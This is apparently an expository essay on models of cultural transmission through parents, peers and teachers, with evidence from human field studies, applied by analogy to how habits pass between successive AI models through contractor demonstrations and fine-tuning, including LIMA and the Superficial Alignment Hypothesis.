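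The speed labels go back to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book. Hewlett and colleagues relied on its mathematics when they labelled vertical transmission "slow" in 2002. They described horizontal transmission as an epidemic, in which a trait spreads faster the more often people meet. Hewlett and colleagues kept that condition in their 2024 paper, writing that horizontal and oblique change can be rapid "if contact between individuals is frequent".

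Anthropologists and archaeologists also described change as "very slow" under many-to-one transmission and "very rapid" under one-to-many. *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) calls the arguments for these labels semi-quantitative and tests them with explicit models. Feldman was one of the theory's founders, and others had drawn these predictions partly from his work.

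### Learning from two parents

*Model 6*, a chapter of an online tutorial, rebuilds the 1981 models in simplified form. A trait has two variants, A and B, and *p* is the share of people with A. Couples form at random, and each child learns from both parents.

| Mother | Father | Share of couples | Chance that the child adopts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | *p*² | 1 |
| A | B | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1/2 + *s*/2 |
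| B | A | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1/2 + *s*/2 |
| B | B | (1 − *p*)² | 0 |

The number *s* measures the child's bias towards A when the parents differ. At 0 the child is equally likely to take A or B, and at 1 the child always takes A. A negative value means the child is biased towards B.

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the share of A among the children:

*p*′ = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *s*) = *p* + *s* · *p*(1 − *p*)

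If 1 percent of people have A and *s* is 0.1, the gain is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099. A rises from 1 percent to 1.099 percent in one generation.

A trait that both parents share is hard to displace because the bias acts only in mixed couples. In this example, both partners have B in 98.01 percent of couples, and all their children will have B. Only 1.98 percent of couples are mixed, so even the strongest possible bias could raise A to no more than 1.99 percent in the next generation.

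A spreads even more slowly when people choose partners with the same variant. If a fraction *a* of people do so, the gain shrinks to *s*(1 − *a*) · *p*(1 − *p*). With *a* = 0.4 it falls to 0.00059, and if everyone does so, A doesn't spread at all.

Part of this resistance comes from the table's assumption that a child of two B parents always adopts B. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's general version, that probability can be lower. If only 1 percent of such children picked up A on their own, they would add 0.0098 to A's share, about ten times what the bias adds.

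The equation does not depend on parenthood either. A learner who copies one randomly chosen adult, with the same bias towards A, produces the same *p*′. Change is slow because the learner consults so few people.

### Learning from peers

In *Model 6*, children learn from their peers after they have learned from their parents. Each looks at *n* others of the same age. If at least one of them has A, a learner with B switches to A with probability *s*. The chance that none of the *n* has A is (1 − *p*′)ⁿ, so the share after peer learning is

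*p*″ = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′) · *s* · (1 − (1 − *p*′)ⁿ)

If the parents are unbiased, *p*′ stays at 0.01 and any gain comes from peers alone. With *s* at 0.1 again and one peer, the last bracket is 0.01 and the gain is 0.00099, the same as biased learning from two parents produced. With five peers, the chance of meeting at least one person with A is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, so the gain is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.049, or about 0.00485, nearly five times as much.

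Repeating these steps shows how long A takes to spread from 1 percent.

| Source | Share after one generation | Generations to reach 50% | Generations to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents | 1.099% | 48 | 92 |
| One peer | 1.099% | 48 | 92 |
| Five peers | 1.485% | 14 | 52 |

Extra peers speed the spread of trait A mostly while it is rare. A takes 38 generations to go from 50 to 99 percent when learners have five peers, and 44 when they learn from their parents. By then nearly everyone has encountered A, and the pace depends on how readily they adopt it.

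Repetition can also make a trait spread faster among peers. Aoki and colleagues trace the usual claim about horizontal transmission to models with separate generations, in which people learn from their parents once but can learn from peers many times before the next generation arrives. Ten rounds of learning, each from a single peer, would raise A from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent within one generation. This difference between parents and peers is real, but it comes from the number of opportunities to learn, so a teacher who saw the same pupils ten times would have the same advantage.

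The learner's rule for switching matters just as much. In the peer equation, people with A never go back to B. The chapter suggests this is because anyone who has tried A knows it is better, but notes that readers may think this assumption gives peers too much weight. If people with A could return to B by the same rule, with one peer the gains and losses would cancel and A would not spread.

With five peers, A would still gain, because switching whenever any peer has the other variant favours the rarer variant. Almost everyone with the rare variant already meets the common one, so adding peers hardly increases the losses, but it greatly increases everyone else's chance of meeting the rare one. In the example, A would gain 0.00485 and lose about 0.001. A learner who followed the majority of the same five peers would ignore A.

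### When parents and peers favour opposite variants

Parents may discourage smoking while peers encourage it. *Model 6* gives such a case, with a parental bias of 0.2 against smoking, a peer bias of 0.1 towards it, five peers, and a tenth of people choosing like-minded partners. Smoking spreads from 1 percent and levels off at about 60 percent, so smoking and not smoking both persist indefinitely.

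If each learner has many peers, the balance lies near

*p*\* = *h* / ((1 − *a*) · *v* · (1 − *h*))

where *h* is the strength of the peers' bias and *v* the strength of the parents' bias against them. The example gives 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.617, and the simulation ended at 0.613. If the parents' bias were below about 0.12, the formula would give more than 1, which means that smoking would take over completely.

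Peers therefore don't always replace a trait, even when they spread its rival quickly, because they have to win over each new generation after its parents have taught it. A moderately strong parental bias is enough to preserve the older trait. The usual prediction of fast turnover leaves out this parental influence.

### How often one trait replaces another

These equations follow one favoured variant as it spreads. Aoki and colleagues instead calculated how often new variants replace old ones over a very long time. Their population has *N* members. One person is born and learns, then another dies, and the cycle repeats. Most innovations disappear, but occasionally one reaches fixation, the point at which everybody has it. The long-run rate of change is

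*R* = *N* · *u* · π

where *u* is the number of innovations each person makes in a generation, and π is the chance that any one of them reaches fixation.

Suppose that nobody prefers either variant and that neither affects survival or family size. If each newborn copies a random member of the population, every member's variant has the same chance of eventually spreading to everyone. A single innovation therefore has a 1/*N* chance of doing so. A larger population produces more innovations, but each is less likely to spread to everyone. These two effects cancel, so *R* equals *u*.

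Without selection or preference, vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission have the same long-run rate of change in this model. A parent is then a random member of the population, so copying a parent gives the same rate as copying a random person. Copying peers or older adults also gives this rate, because people of all ages live side by side and a newborn may copy any of them. This is the clearest theoretical result against treating the route as a cause of the speed of change.

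The rule learners use to copy others greatly affects the speed of change. Aoki and colleagues compared random copying with three other rules. Under the conformist rule, a newborn looks at four people and almost always adopts the majority's variant. Under the best-of-k rule, the newborn looks at four people and adopts the new variant if any of them has it. Under the teacher rule, every newborn copies the same person until that person dies and is replaced by a random survivor. The table gives the results for 25 people, roughly the size of a hunter-gatherer band.

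| Rule | Chance that one person's innovation reaches fixation | Average generations to fixation, when it happens | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying (oblique) | 0.04 | 24 | 1 |
| Conformist | 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Best-of-k | 0.785 | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| Teacher | 0.52 for the teacher's, 0.02 for anyone else's | 4.1 for the teacher's, 5.1 for anyone else's | 1.52 |

The rates assume that each person makes one innovation per generation, except the teacher, who makes two. The number is arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

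When learners observe four people, a successful innovation comes along about once in 296,000 generations under the conformist rule, which is roughly as long as hominids have existed. Best-of-k learners replace traits almost six million times as often. Adding a fifth demonstrator raises a best-of-k innovation's chance of success from 0.785 to 0.836, but cuts a conformist innovation's chance more than 8,000-fold.

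Aoki and colleagues point out that the conformist rule here is stricter than the forms other theorists usually use, and they warn against reading any of these rates as realistic. A milder rule would slow change less.

Their result for teachers contradicts the "very rapid" label. The teacher's innovations succeed 52 percent of the time and those of the other 24 people succeed 2 percent of the time, so the total is

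2 × 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.52

The whole increase over random copying comes from assuming that the teacher innovates twice as often as everyone else. If the teacher innovates as often as everyone else, the first term falls to 0.52 and the total returns to 1. If the teacher innovates half as often, the rate is 0.74, slower than with random copying. Concentrating influence in one person makes that person's ideas far more likely to spread but halves everyone else's chances.

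The label "rapid" is understandable, though, because a successful innovation by the teacher takes over in about four generations, compared with 24 under random copying. But over the long run, takeovers are no more frequent unless teachers keep producing new ideas, and Aoki and colleagues leave open whether they do. Teachers may know more and have more outside contacts, while other people may be more willing to experiment.

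The equality between routes also depends on the variants being equally good for the people who have them. If people with the old variant die at a rate one ninth higher, a new variant's chance under random copying rises from 0.04 to 0.108, and the long-run rate rises to 2.7. Copying parents again gives the same result if people with either variant have families of the same size.

### When a trait affects family size

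Once family size enters the calculation, the routes do differ, but in the opposite direction from the usual prediction. Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2019), in *Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space*, consider a population where each child copies a parent with probability ρ and a random adult of the parents' generation otherwise. People with A have 1 + *s* children for every child that people with B have. In each generation, the share of A grows by

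ρ · *s* · *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *s* · *p*)

Now *s* is an advantage in reproduction, and children have no preference of their own. Having more children spreads A only if those children learn it from their parents. With *p* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, the frequency of A rises by about 0.00099 if all children copy their parents, by half that if half of them do, and not at all if they all copy other adults.

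Ram and colleagues describe the share of individuals who learn from non-parents as masked from selection, "for better or worse". In nineteenth-century Italy, this masking helped the preference for small families spread.

Whether vertical transmission is slow therefore depends on what makes the new trait spread. It is the slower route for a trait that learners like and the faster route for a trait that leads people to have more children.

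### When it pays to copy parents

Natural selection may also shape whom people choose to learn from. McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, modelled this choice partly because they found the field evidence on parental influence ambiguous. In their model, a gene makes each person one of three kinds of learner. Some work out the best behaviour for themselves, which always succeeds but lowers their fitness. Others copy a parent, and the rest copy an unrelated adult. The environment occasionally changes without warning, which makes everything people already know out of date.

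Copying parents has an advantage when good behaviour leads to larger families, because the child's existence is then weak evidence that its parents did something right. In one of their examples, a couple who both behave well have four children, a couple with one well-behaved partner have three, and a couple who both behave badly have two. A child who copies a randomly chosen parent acquires the good behaviour with probability

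(4 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 9 = 0.611

The same child could copy one of the four adults who are not its parents. For children of the first couple, only one of those four behaves well. For the second couple's children it is two, and for the third couple's it is three. The probability is then

(4 × 1/4 + 3 × 2/4 + 2 × 3/4) / 9 = 0.444

The small population exaggerates the gap. In a large population with the same mix, removing a child's own parents from the pool would make almost no difference, and copying a random adult would succeed half the time.

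The advantage of copying parents disappears if good behaviour improves a child's chance of surviving to adulthood but has no effect on family size. Every couple then has the same number of children, so being born is no evidence that one's parents behave well. Selection favours copying parents in this case only if they are easier to copy accurately than other people.

A stable environment also favours copying parents. In the family-size version, copying parents can dominate if the chance that the environment changes in each generation is smaller than the fraction of fitness lost by learning independently. If that loss is 7 percent, the environment has to change less often than about once in 14 generations. Simulations suggested that this calculation somewhat overstates how often copying parents dominates, especially when selection is strong.

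Just after the environment changes, only people who work things out for themselves have the right behaviour. Anyone who inherited the habit of copying has at least one parent who also copies, and that parent's behaviour is now out of date. Unrelated adults are a better source because more of them may be independent learners. In an example by McElreath and Strimling, a child who copies a parent just after a change has a one-in-ten chance of acquiring the new behaviour, compared with two in ten for a child who copies someone else. Over several generations, parents become as good a source as unrelated adults, and may even become a better one, unless the environment changes again first.

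These results imply that the route depends on the subject. McElreath and Strimling expect people to copy their own mothers when learning to look after babies, but to show no such preference when learning to find food. Learning from parents may suit navigation by the stars, which stays useful for centuries, whereas knowledge of where to hunt goes out of date when the animals move.

Acerbi and Parisi's mushroom-eating networks also adapted faster to change when they learned partly from peers. After 100 generations, the researchers swapped which mushrooms were edible and which were poisonous. Networks that learned only from elders kept acquiring the old behaviour. Networks adapted much faster when about 30 percent of their learning came from peers, whose random starting weights did not encode the old rule. When a simulated gene controlled how much each network learned from peers, selection raised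 that share after the switch.

Peers had this advantage largely because of their ignorance, so it doesn't extend to contractors, whom companies hire for what they already know. A company can get much the same benefit by restoring weights it saved before the model learned the unwanted habit.

### A small group with one set of instructions

Of these learning rules, random copying is the closest to fine-tuning on contractors' answers, because fine-tuning by itself reproduces whatever split exists among the contractors. If each contractor writes the same number of similar answers, one contractor in 40 with a new habit has the same effect as 100 in a workforce of 4,000. Adding contractors speeds up the spread of the habit only if it also raises the proportion who have it.

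The conformist rate doesn't apply here either, even though Aoki and colleagues use conformist transmission as their model of many-to-one transmission. Change is slow in that model because learners discard minority habits, whereas a new instruction to all the contractors can make a rare habit universal at once.

Instructions also reduce the number of independent sources. Suppose that a habit is the choice of 1 percent of potential contractors, and that there is also a 1 percent chance of the guidelines requiring it. If the contractors decide for themselves, at least one person in a random group of 40 will have the habit with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. If the guidelines settle the matter, all 40 do the same thing, and the chance that the habit appears is 1 percent, as it would be with a single writer. If the guidelines settle nine such matters out of ten, the average chance is

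0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.042

or about 4 percent.

When guidelines determine what contractors demonstrate, whoever writes the guidelines is the closest equivalent to the teacher in Aoki and colleagues' theory. The theory then predicts that a habit will persist from one model to the next for as long as the relevant instruction stays in force, even if the company replaces every contractor. If the instruction changes, the next model trained only on new demonstrations should acquire the new habit. The speed of change therefore depends on how often the people in charge revise the guidelines, regardless of whether we call the contractors parents, teachers or peers.

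Habits that the guidelines leave open should vary more between models. If one person in a hundred has a habit, two thirds of random groups of 40 would include nobody who has it, so most models trained on such groups would lack it. The habit could return with the next round of hiring, since some people in the wider pool of applicants still have it.

Successors often learn partly from their predecessors, which slows replacement. Let ρ now be the share of relevant examples that the previous model writes, and suppose that all the others follow a new instruction. If each model reproduces its examples in proportion, the old habit's share after *t* releases is

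ρᵗ

times its original share. With ρ = 0.5, an eighth of it remains after three releases. With ρ = 0.9, nearly half remains after seven. A company that filters out answers with the old habit would remove it sooner. This looks like the slow vertical transmission of the original prediction, but the delay comes entirely from how much old output the company reuses, and a rival's old output would cause the same delay.

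Testing these predictions would require knowing how common the habit is in each round of demonstrations, how often the company changes the relevant instruction, how many examples an earlier model wrote, and how independently contractors write. Researchers could measure that independence by giving several contractors the same prompts, once with the guidelines and once without, and comparing what they write. The agreement rates from OpenAI's 2022 project don't measure this, because they concern rankings.

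A developer could measure the remaining unknown, the model's own bias, by fine-tuning copies of one base model on sets of demonstrations in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the answers show a habit, then counting how often each copy shows it on new prompts. If the percentages matched, that would indicate random copying. If the copies trained on 10 and 30 percent showed the habit less often than their training data did, and the copies trained on 70 and 90 percent showed it more often, fine-tuning would be acting like a conformist learner, and new habits would be much harder to establish.

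## Evidence from human populations on route and persistence

Researchers who study people can't give different demonstrations to copies of the same child, as a developer can with copies of a model, so they rely on surveys, interviews and fieldwork. To test the prediction about parents, they would need to know both where people learned a trait and how long it lasted in the population. The studies usually cited for the prediction measured one and inferred the other.

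### Students, parents and friends

In 1982, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues published the best-known survey. As Tamariz and colleagues describe it, biology undergraduates at Stanford answered 38 questions about religion, politics, entertainment, sports, beliefs and habits, then gave the same questions to their parents and two friends. Both parents replied for 203 students, and two friends replied for 98.

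*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* reports that students' answers correlated with their parents' at 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, while correlations with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Parents had a weaker influence on beliefs such as belief in horoscopes and habits such as drinking coffee. The effects of the two parents mostly added up, so parents who agreed had no extra influence beyond the sum of their separate effects.

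These correlations measure how closely students resemble their parents, not how long a trait lasts. If every student went to church exactly half as often as their parents, the correlation would be perfect even though attendance was halving every generation. A trait can also persist without any correlation. As Tamariz and colleagues point out, if everyone in a country has the same religion, students resemble their own mothers no more than they resemble anyone else's. Even if the religion were a thousand years old, the survey data would show no sign of parental transmission.

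Tamariz and colleagues repeated the survey between 2020 and 2023 with 1,905 students at a university in Perth, Australia, and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. They asked 27 updated questions and grouped most of the answers into eight themes.

| Correlation with | Religion, Stanford | Religion, Perth | Politics, Stanford | Politics, Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
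| Friends | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Tamariz and colleagues take the similarity between the two surveys to suggest that religion and politics are "culturally stable, persistent traits". But the surveys show only that students in Perth resembled their parents about as much as students at Stanford had forty years earlier, not that either group shared its grandparents' beliefs. Religion also had the highest correlation between friends in both surveys, so if resemblance to friends were a sign of rapid turnover, religion should change faster than any other trait surveyed.

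Tamariz and colleagues analysed 582 groups, each including a student, at least one parent and at least one friend, to separate the influence of parents from that of friends. With friends held constant, the standardised effect of parents on religiosity was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for friends. For politics the effects were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. Friends had slightly larger effects than parents on environmentalism, health, screen use and social life, and neither seemed to matter much for music or reading.

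A smaller set of 223 groups also included grandparents. The grandparents' total effect on students' religiosity was 0.33, of which 0.27 came through the parents. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring persistence, but the grandparents described their religion in the 2020s, not what they had taught their children in the 1970s.

The Perth figures can also illustrate how a trait might decline despite strong parental transmission. Tamariz and colleagues split religiosity scores at the average and estimated how likely a student was to fall in the religious half. The chance was 10 percent if neither parents nor friends were religious. Religious parents added 42 percentage points and religious friends added 18. If these figures were true chances of transmission, and *r* were the share of parents who are religious, the share of students, *r*′, would be

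*r*′ = 0.10 + 0.42*r* + 0.18*r*′

The last term contains *r*′ because friends belong to the students' own generation. If religion started at 50 percent among parents, it would fall to 38 percent in one generation and 32 percent in the next, before settling at 25 percent. By the same calculation, right-wing politics, where parents add only 19 points, would fall from 50 to 30 percent in one generation and settle at 23 percent. Religion falls more slowly because its parental link is stronger, as predicted. However, the calculation assumes that outside influences stay constant and that students resemble their parents because their parents influenced them.

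### Genes and communities

That second assumption is doubtful. McElreath and Strimling object that the Stanford correlations could come partly from shared genes and partly from other people who resembled the parents but whom the survey left out. They cite a review that found little or no correlation between parents and children in traits such as personality after accounting for genes.

Genes alone are unlikely to explain why children resemble their parents in religion. In the simplest genetic model, where couples pair up at random, the correlation between one parent and a child cannot exceed 0.5, even if genes determine the trait completely. The correlation in Perth was 0.59. Couples tend to share a religion, which raises the limit, so genes could still contribute a good deal. Twin studies that Tamariz and colleagues cite found strong genetic influence on religiosity in adults but not in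 children, so some of the resemblance that lasts into middle age may come from genes rather than from parents' teaching.

The objection about other people is harder to answer. In Perth, students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, although the survey assumed no direct connection between the two groups. Tamariz and colleagues suggest that the population is partly made up of religious clusters, where Protestant students, for instance, tend to have Protestant relatives and friends. Australian students in *Social learning of scientific and religious views* (2026) also reported learning about religion from several sources. A child raised in a religious cluster might keep the family's religion largely because many other people support it.

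### What the Aka remember and what observers see

Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza applied the theory in a field study, *Cultural Transmission among Aka Pygmies* (1986). Fogarty and colleagues call it one of the first to quantify cultural transmission, at a time when most related work concerned values, attitudes and personality. Aka adults, adolescents and children said how they had learned 50 skills and pieces of knowledge. Parents and grandparents accounted for 84.5 percent of the transmission. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that fathers generally taught their sons how to get food and mothers taught their daughters.

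McElreath and Strimling point out that the only evidence here of learning from parents is self-report. They cite the anthropologist Robert Aunger, who argued that people often name their parents because that is the accepted answer. Comparing behaviour would not have shown whom people learned from, because the Aka varied so little that almost any pattern of learning could have produced the same adults. Even accurate memories would not show that what people learn from their parents is hard to replace. A woman may correctly remember learning to make nets from her mother and still adopt a neighbour's better method as soon as she sees it.

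Aunger's own study of food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa gives an example of replacement. People first acquired taboos from their parents, but what they later learned from other adults greatly affected which taboos they ended up with.

In 2024, Hewlett and colleagues compared interviews with direct observation. Interviewers asked 421 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia about 81 skills for men and 62 for women. For the observations, researchers followed Aka and BaYaka children and adolescents and recorded whom they learned from.

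| People and method | Parents | Grandparents and elders | Same generation | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' men, interviews | 45.5% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Tsimane' women, interviews | 53.3% | 9.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Aka in middle childhood, observation | 14.1% | 2.3% | 56.3% | 27.3% |
| Aka adolescents, observation | 14.4% | 0% | 27.7% | 57.9% |
| BaYaka in middle childhood, observation | 10.7% | 1.1% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
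| BaYaka adolescents, observation | 4.8% | 0% | 86.0% | 9.2% |

Tsimane' adults did not necessarily exaggerate their parents' role by a factor of three or four. They are a different people from the Aka, and they were describing their whole lives, including infancy, when parents do most of the teaching (71.4 percent in another Aka study). Observers usually spend only four to eight hours with each child, and they may miss what parents pass on at night to children who sleep beside them. The BaYaka figures also cover only the teaching of subsistence skills, while the Aka figures include all kinds of learning.

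The two methods probably measure different things as well. If a mother shows her daughter how to dig up a yam, and the girl then practises with friends on fifty afternoons, she may name her mother if asked thirty years later, whereas an observer at the time would mostly have recorded the friends. Neither answer is wrong, but the daughter's would suggest vertical transmission and the observer's horizontal.

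Data on spear hunting among the Chabu of Ethiopia allow a comparison within a single people. When researchers asked 50 adult men how they had learned it, 80 percent mentioned their fathers. Among 28 adolescent boys, only 14 percent did. But the researchers may have asked the boys a different question. Hewlett and colleagues describe it in one passage as how the boys had learned, and in another as whom they preferred to hunt with. They also give two figures, 60 and 42 percent, for the share of boys who named adults other than their parents.

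A smaller BaYaka study suggests that the wording may not explain much of the gap. Researchers asked 20 adolescents who had taught them to hunt with spears and whom they would like to learn from. Fathers made up 18.5 percent of answers to the first question and 15.9 percent of answers to the second. If the Chabu are similar, the gap between men and boys has more to do with age than with wording. The men may have learned more from their fathers after adolescence, or come to remember their fathers' role as larger than it was. Fathers may also have taught more when the men were young.

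None of these studies followed a skill over several generations. But Hewlett and colleagues also describe hunter-gatherer culture as highly conserved, with similar customs of sharing, equality and childcare across very different environments. In *Where innovations flourish*, children did about three quarters of the observed teaching among the Hadza of Tanzania and the BaYaka, even though adults were within sight or hearing more than half of the time. If the parents' share of teaching determined persistence, cultures where children learn mostly from one another should change quickly. Hewlett and colleagues think other relatives and the whole camp help conserve hunter-gatherer culture.

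### Customs that moved with people

Studies that compare whole societies come closer to measuring persistence. *Cultural variation in Africa* (Guglielmino, Viganotti and colleagues, 1995) examined 47 traits using the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of the world's societies. According to *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture*, the study treated related languages as a sign of inheritance, geographic closeness as a sign of borrowing, and similar vegetation as a sign of adaptation to local conditions. Kinship and family customs were especially conservative.

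In 2002, Hewlett and colleagues added genetic data and compared 36 African ethnic groups in 630 pairs. They looked at 109 variants of 42 customs, such as the mode of marriage. If groups that live far apart but have similar genes or languages share a variant, their ancestors probably carried it with them when they moved, whereas unrelated neighbours that share one probably borrowed it.

| Best explanation | Number of variants | Examples |
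|---|---|---|
| Migrating people carried it | 20 | No marriage with first or second cousins; clan neighbourhoods |
| Neighbours borrowed it | 12 | Flat roofs; rectangular houses |
| Several explanations fit | 9 | Matrilineal clans |
| Groups developed it separately | 4 | Choosing a headman by election or consensus |
| Two explanations partly fit | 29 | |
| No clear explanation | 35 | |

Of the 17 kinship, family and community variants with a clear result, 10 had travelled with migrating people. Only one of the eight house construction variants had done so, and five had spread between neighbours. This is evidence that some subjects change more slowly than others, although the 20 variants in the first row are less than a fifth of the total.

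The study is much weaker evidence about learning from parents, because the researchers didn't observe anyone learning these customs. They inferred that people had learned a custom from their parents if it had stayed with a population as it moved, and they relied on the mathematical theory for the claim that parental learning conserves customs. Because they used persistence to identify parental learning, the study can't test whether parental learning causes persistence.

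Learning from the whole group produces the same pattern of persistence. McElreath and Strimling give the example of language. Children eagerly learn it from people other than their parents, yet populations keep their languages for centuries. Hewlett and colleagues themselves attribute the conservation of kinship customs partly to this group effect, in which people adopt whatever is common around them.

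Migration between groups is a further problem for the parental explanation. Suppose that everyone learns only from their parents, and that in each generation 5 percent of every group's members come from other groups. The difference between any one group and the rest would then shrink by about 5 percent per generation. After 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, only

0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13

or 13 percent of the original difference would remain. Hewlett and colleagues attribute the genetic similarity of most African populations partly to frequent intermarriage, so some mixing certainly took place. Customs that stayed distinct despite it probably had support from the wider group, for instance because newcomers or their children adopted the local way of doing things.

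### Bangladeshi families in London

Migration can also help separate the influence of parents from that of the surrounding society, because the children of immigrants grow up with both. *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2016) reports the results of a set of psychological tests given to 286 residents of East London. The sample consisted of 108 immigrants who had grown up in Bangladesh, 79 second-generation British Bangladeshis, and 99 people whose parents had also grown up in Britain.

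Two of the tests measured individualism and collectivism, roughly how far people define themselves by their own qualities or by their relationships. Individualism was associated with schooling and the use of British media, which Mesoudi and colleagues took as signs of horizontal transmission. Collectivism was also associated with family contact and religiosity, so they concluded it was partly transmitted vertically. They suggest this difference could explain why individualism has been rising in several countries while collectivism has hardly changed.

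Their own data do not show this difference in speed. The table gives average scores on seven-point scales. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows how far the second generation had moved from the immigrants' score towards the non-migrants' score.

| Measure | Immigrants | Second generation | Non-migrants | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 5.25 | 5.13 | 4.98 | 44% |
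| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 43% |
| Explaining actions by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 | 61% |
| Explaining actions by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 37% |

Individualism, which was supposed to change quickly, had closed the same share of its gap as collectivism. The comparison is rough because the three groups differed so little in individualism that the differences could be due to chance.

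The last two rows seem to fit the prediction better. People's tendency to explain actions by character depended mainly on where they were born, and it had moved further towards the British average. Their tendency to explain actions by circumstances depended mainly on where their parents were born, and it had moved less. But whose birthplace predicts a trait and how far the trait has moved are largely the same fact, because a trait on which the second generation still resembles the immigrants will fit a model based on parents' birthplace, whoever taught it. The researchers also didn't match children with their own parents or measure anyone at two different times.

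The immigrants provide some evidence that learned traits can last. They had arrived in Britain at an average age of about 21, many of them decades earlier, and still differed from their neighbours in collectivism and in how they explained people's behaviour. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that such traits become largely fixed during childhood. If so, what parents teach may last because they teach it early, and what a child learns from a teacher or playmate at the same age might last just as long. But the Ituri food taboos show that early learning doesn't always last.

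### Norms that peers preserve, and families that shrank

Peers can also help a trait persist for a very long time. *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms* traces some Australian norms about how men should behave to the colonial period, when convict men far outnumbered convict women. To look for transmission within families, the researchers compared the attitudes of people with different ancestries, reasoning that only Australian parents would pass on values shaped by local history. Families explained part of the persistence, but transmission between peers at school was also important.

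Italy's falling birth rate is the strongest example of rapid change that learning from parents could not have produced. Suppose that half of all women wanted large families and had five children, the other half wanted small families and had two, and daughters copied their mothers' preferences. Mothers with large families would then raise five sevenths (71 percent) of the next generation. The share of women who wanted small families would fall from 50 percent to 29, then 14, then 6 over the next three generations.

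Italian birth rates, by contrast, fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether small families could have spread because their children were healthier and left more descendants, and finds this implausible, since Italian women could surely have raised more than two children to adulthood. Faithful copying of mothers therefore can't explain the change. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's explanation, that women learned from peers and older women outside the family, fits well. But women could also have changed their minds independently, for example because raising children had become more expensive, so the case doesn't establish how much of the change came from peers or from older women.

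The Italian case is also unusual because a preference about family size directly affects how many children are available to learn it. A preference for a roof style has no such effect, so the case is weak evidence about whether roof styles would change faster through peers.

### The subject or the route

These studies suggest that some subjects, especially religion and kinship, are both learned at home and slow to change. They do not show that learning a trait from parents makes it last, because these subjects have other things in common that could explain their persistence. Children meet them early and often, relatives and neighbours usually agree about them, and people who abandon them can be penalised socially, whereas a new roof design faces much weaker obstacles.

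A better test would compare the same trait learned by different routes. Researchers could measure retention by following people raised in a religion and people who joined it through friends, and recording how many in each group still belonged after twenty years. To measure persistence, they would also need to count how many of the next generation belonged, including children who had learned the religion outside their own families. Converts are usually older when they learn and may differ in personality from people raised in the religion, so the researchers would have to find groups with similar personalities who had learned it at similar ages.

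## Do traits taught by demonstration resist replacement within a model?

A developer can teach copies of one model the same habit from different sources, train every copy on something new, and count how often each copy still shows the habit. No one seems to have published an experiment like this that varies only who wrote the demonstrations. But several studies have measured how well models retain what they learn from demonstrations, and whether they retain what they learn in pretraining any better.

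### LIMA's thousand demonstrations

The idea that demonstrations change a model only superficially comes largely from LIMA, a model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit forum and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves.

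Three quarters of the demonstrations came from people writing for other people. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the signs of this by dropping Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changing "This article" to "The following answer" at the start of wikiHow texts.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 synthetic demonstrations.

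Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain how so few examples could have such a large effect. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, meaning training to behave as people want, mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

Later researchers have accepted the part about style more readily than the part about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". It found that about 100 examples were enough to teach Llama 3 8B the format for answering mathematics problems, but that the model's reasoning kept improving with thousands more. A copy trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations solved 14.7 percent of school mathematics problems, while a copy trained on 1,000 worked problems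 solved 46.5 percent. GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84 percent of the time, so preference tests like LIMA's can reward style over correctness.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, objected that nobody had defined terms such as "knowledge" precisely. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. Such a program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The smallest model they tested has 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 40,000 times the size of those programs.

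Neither LIMA nor these later studies of the hypothesis tested retention. A habit that takes little information to teach may still be hard to lose, just as people can remember a four-digit PIN for decades.

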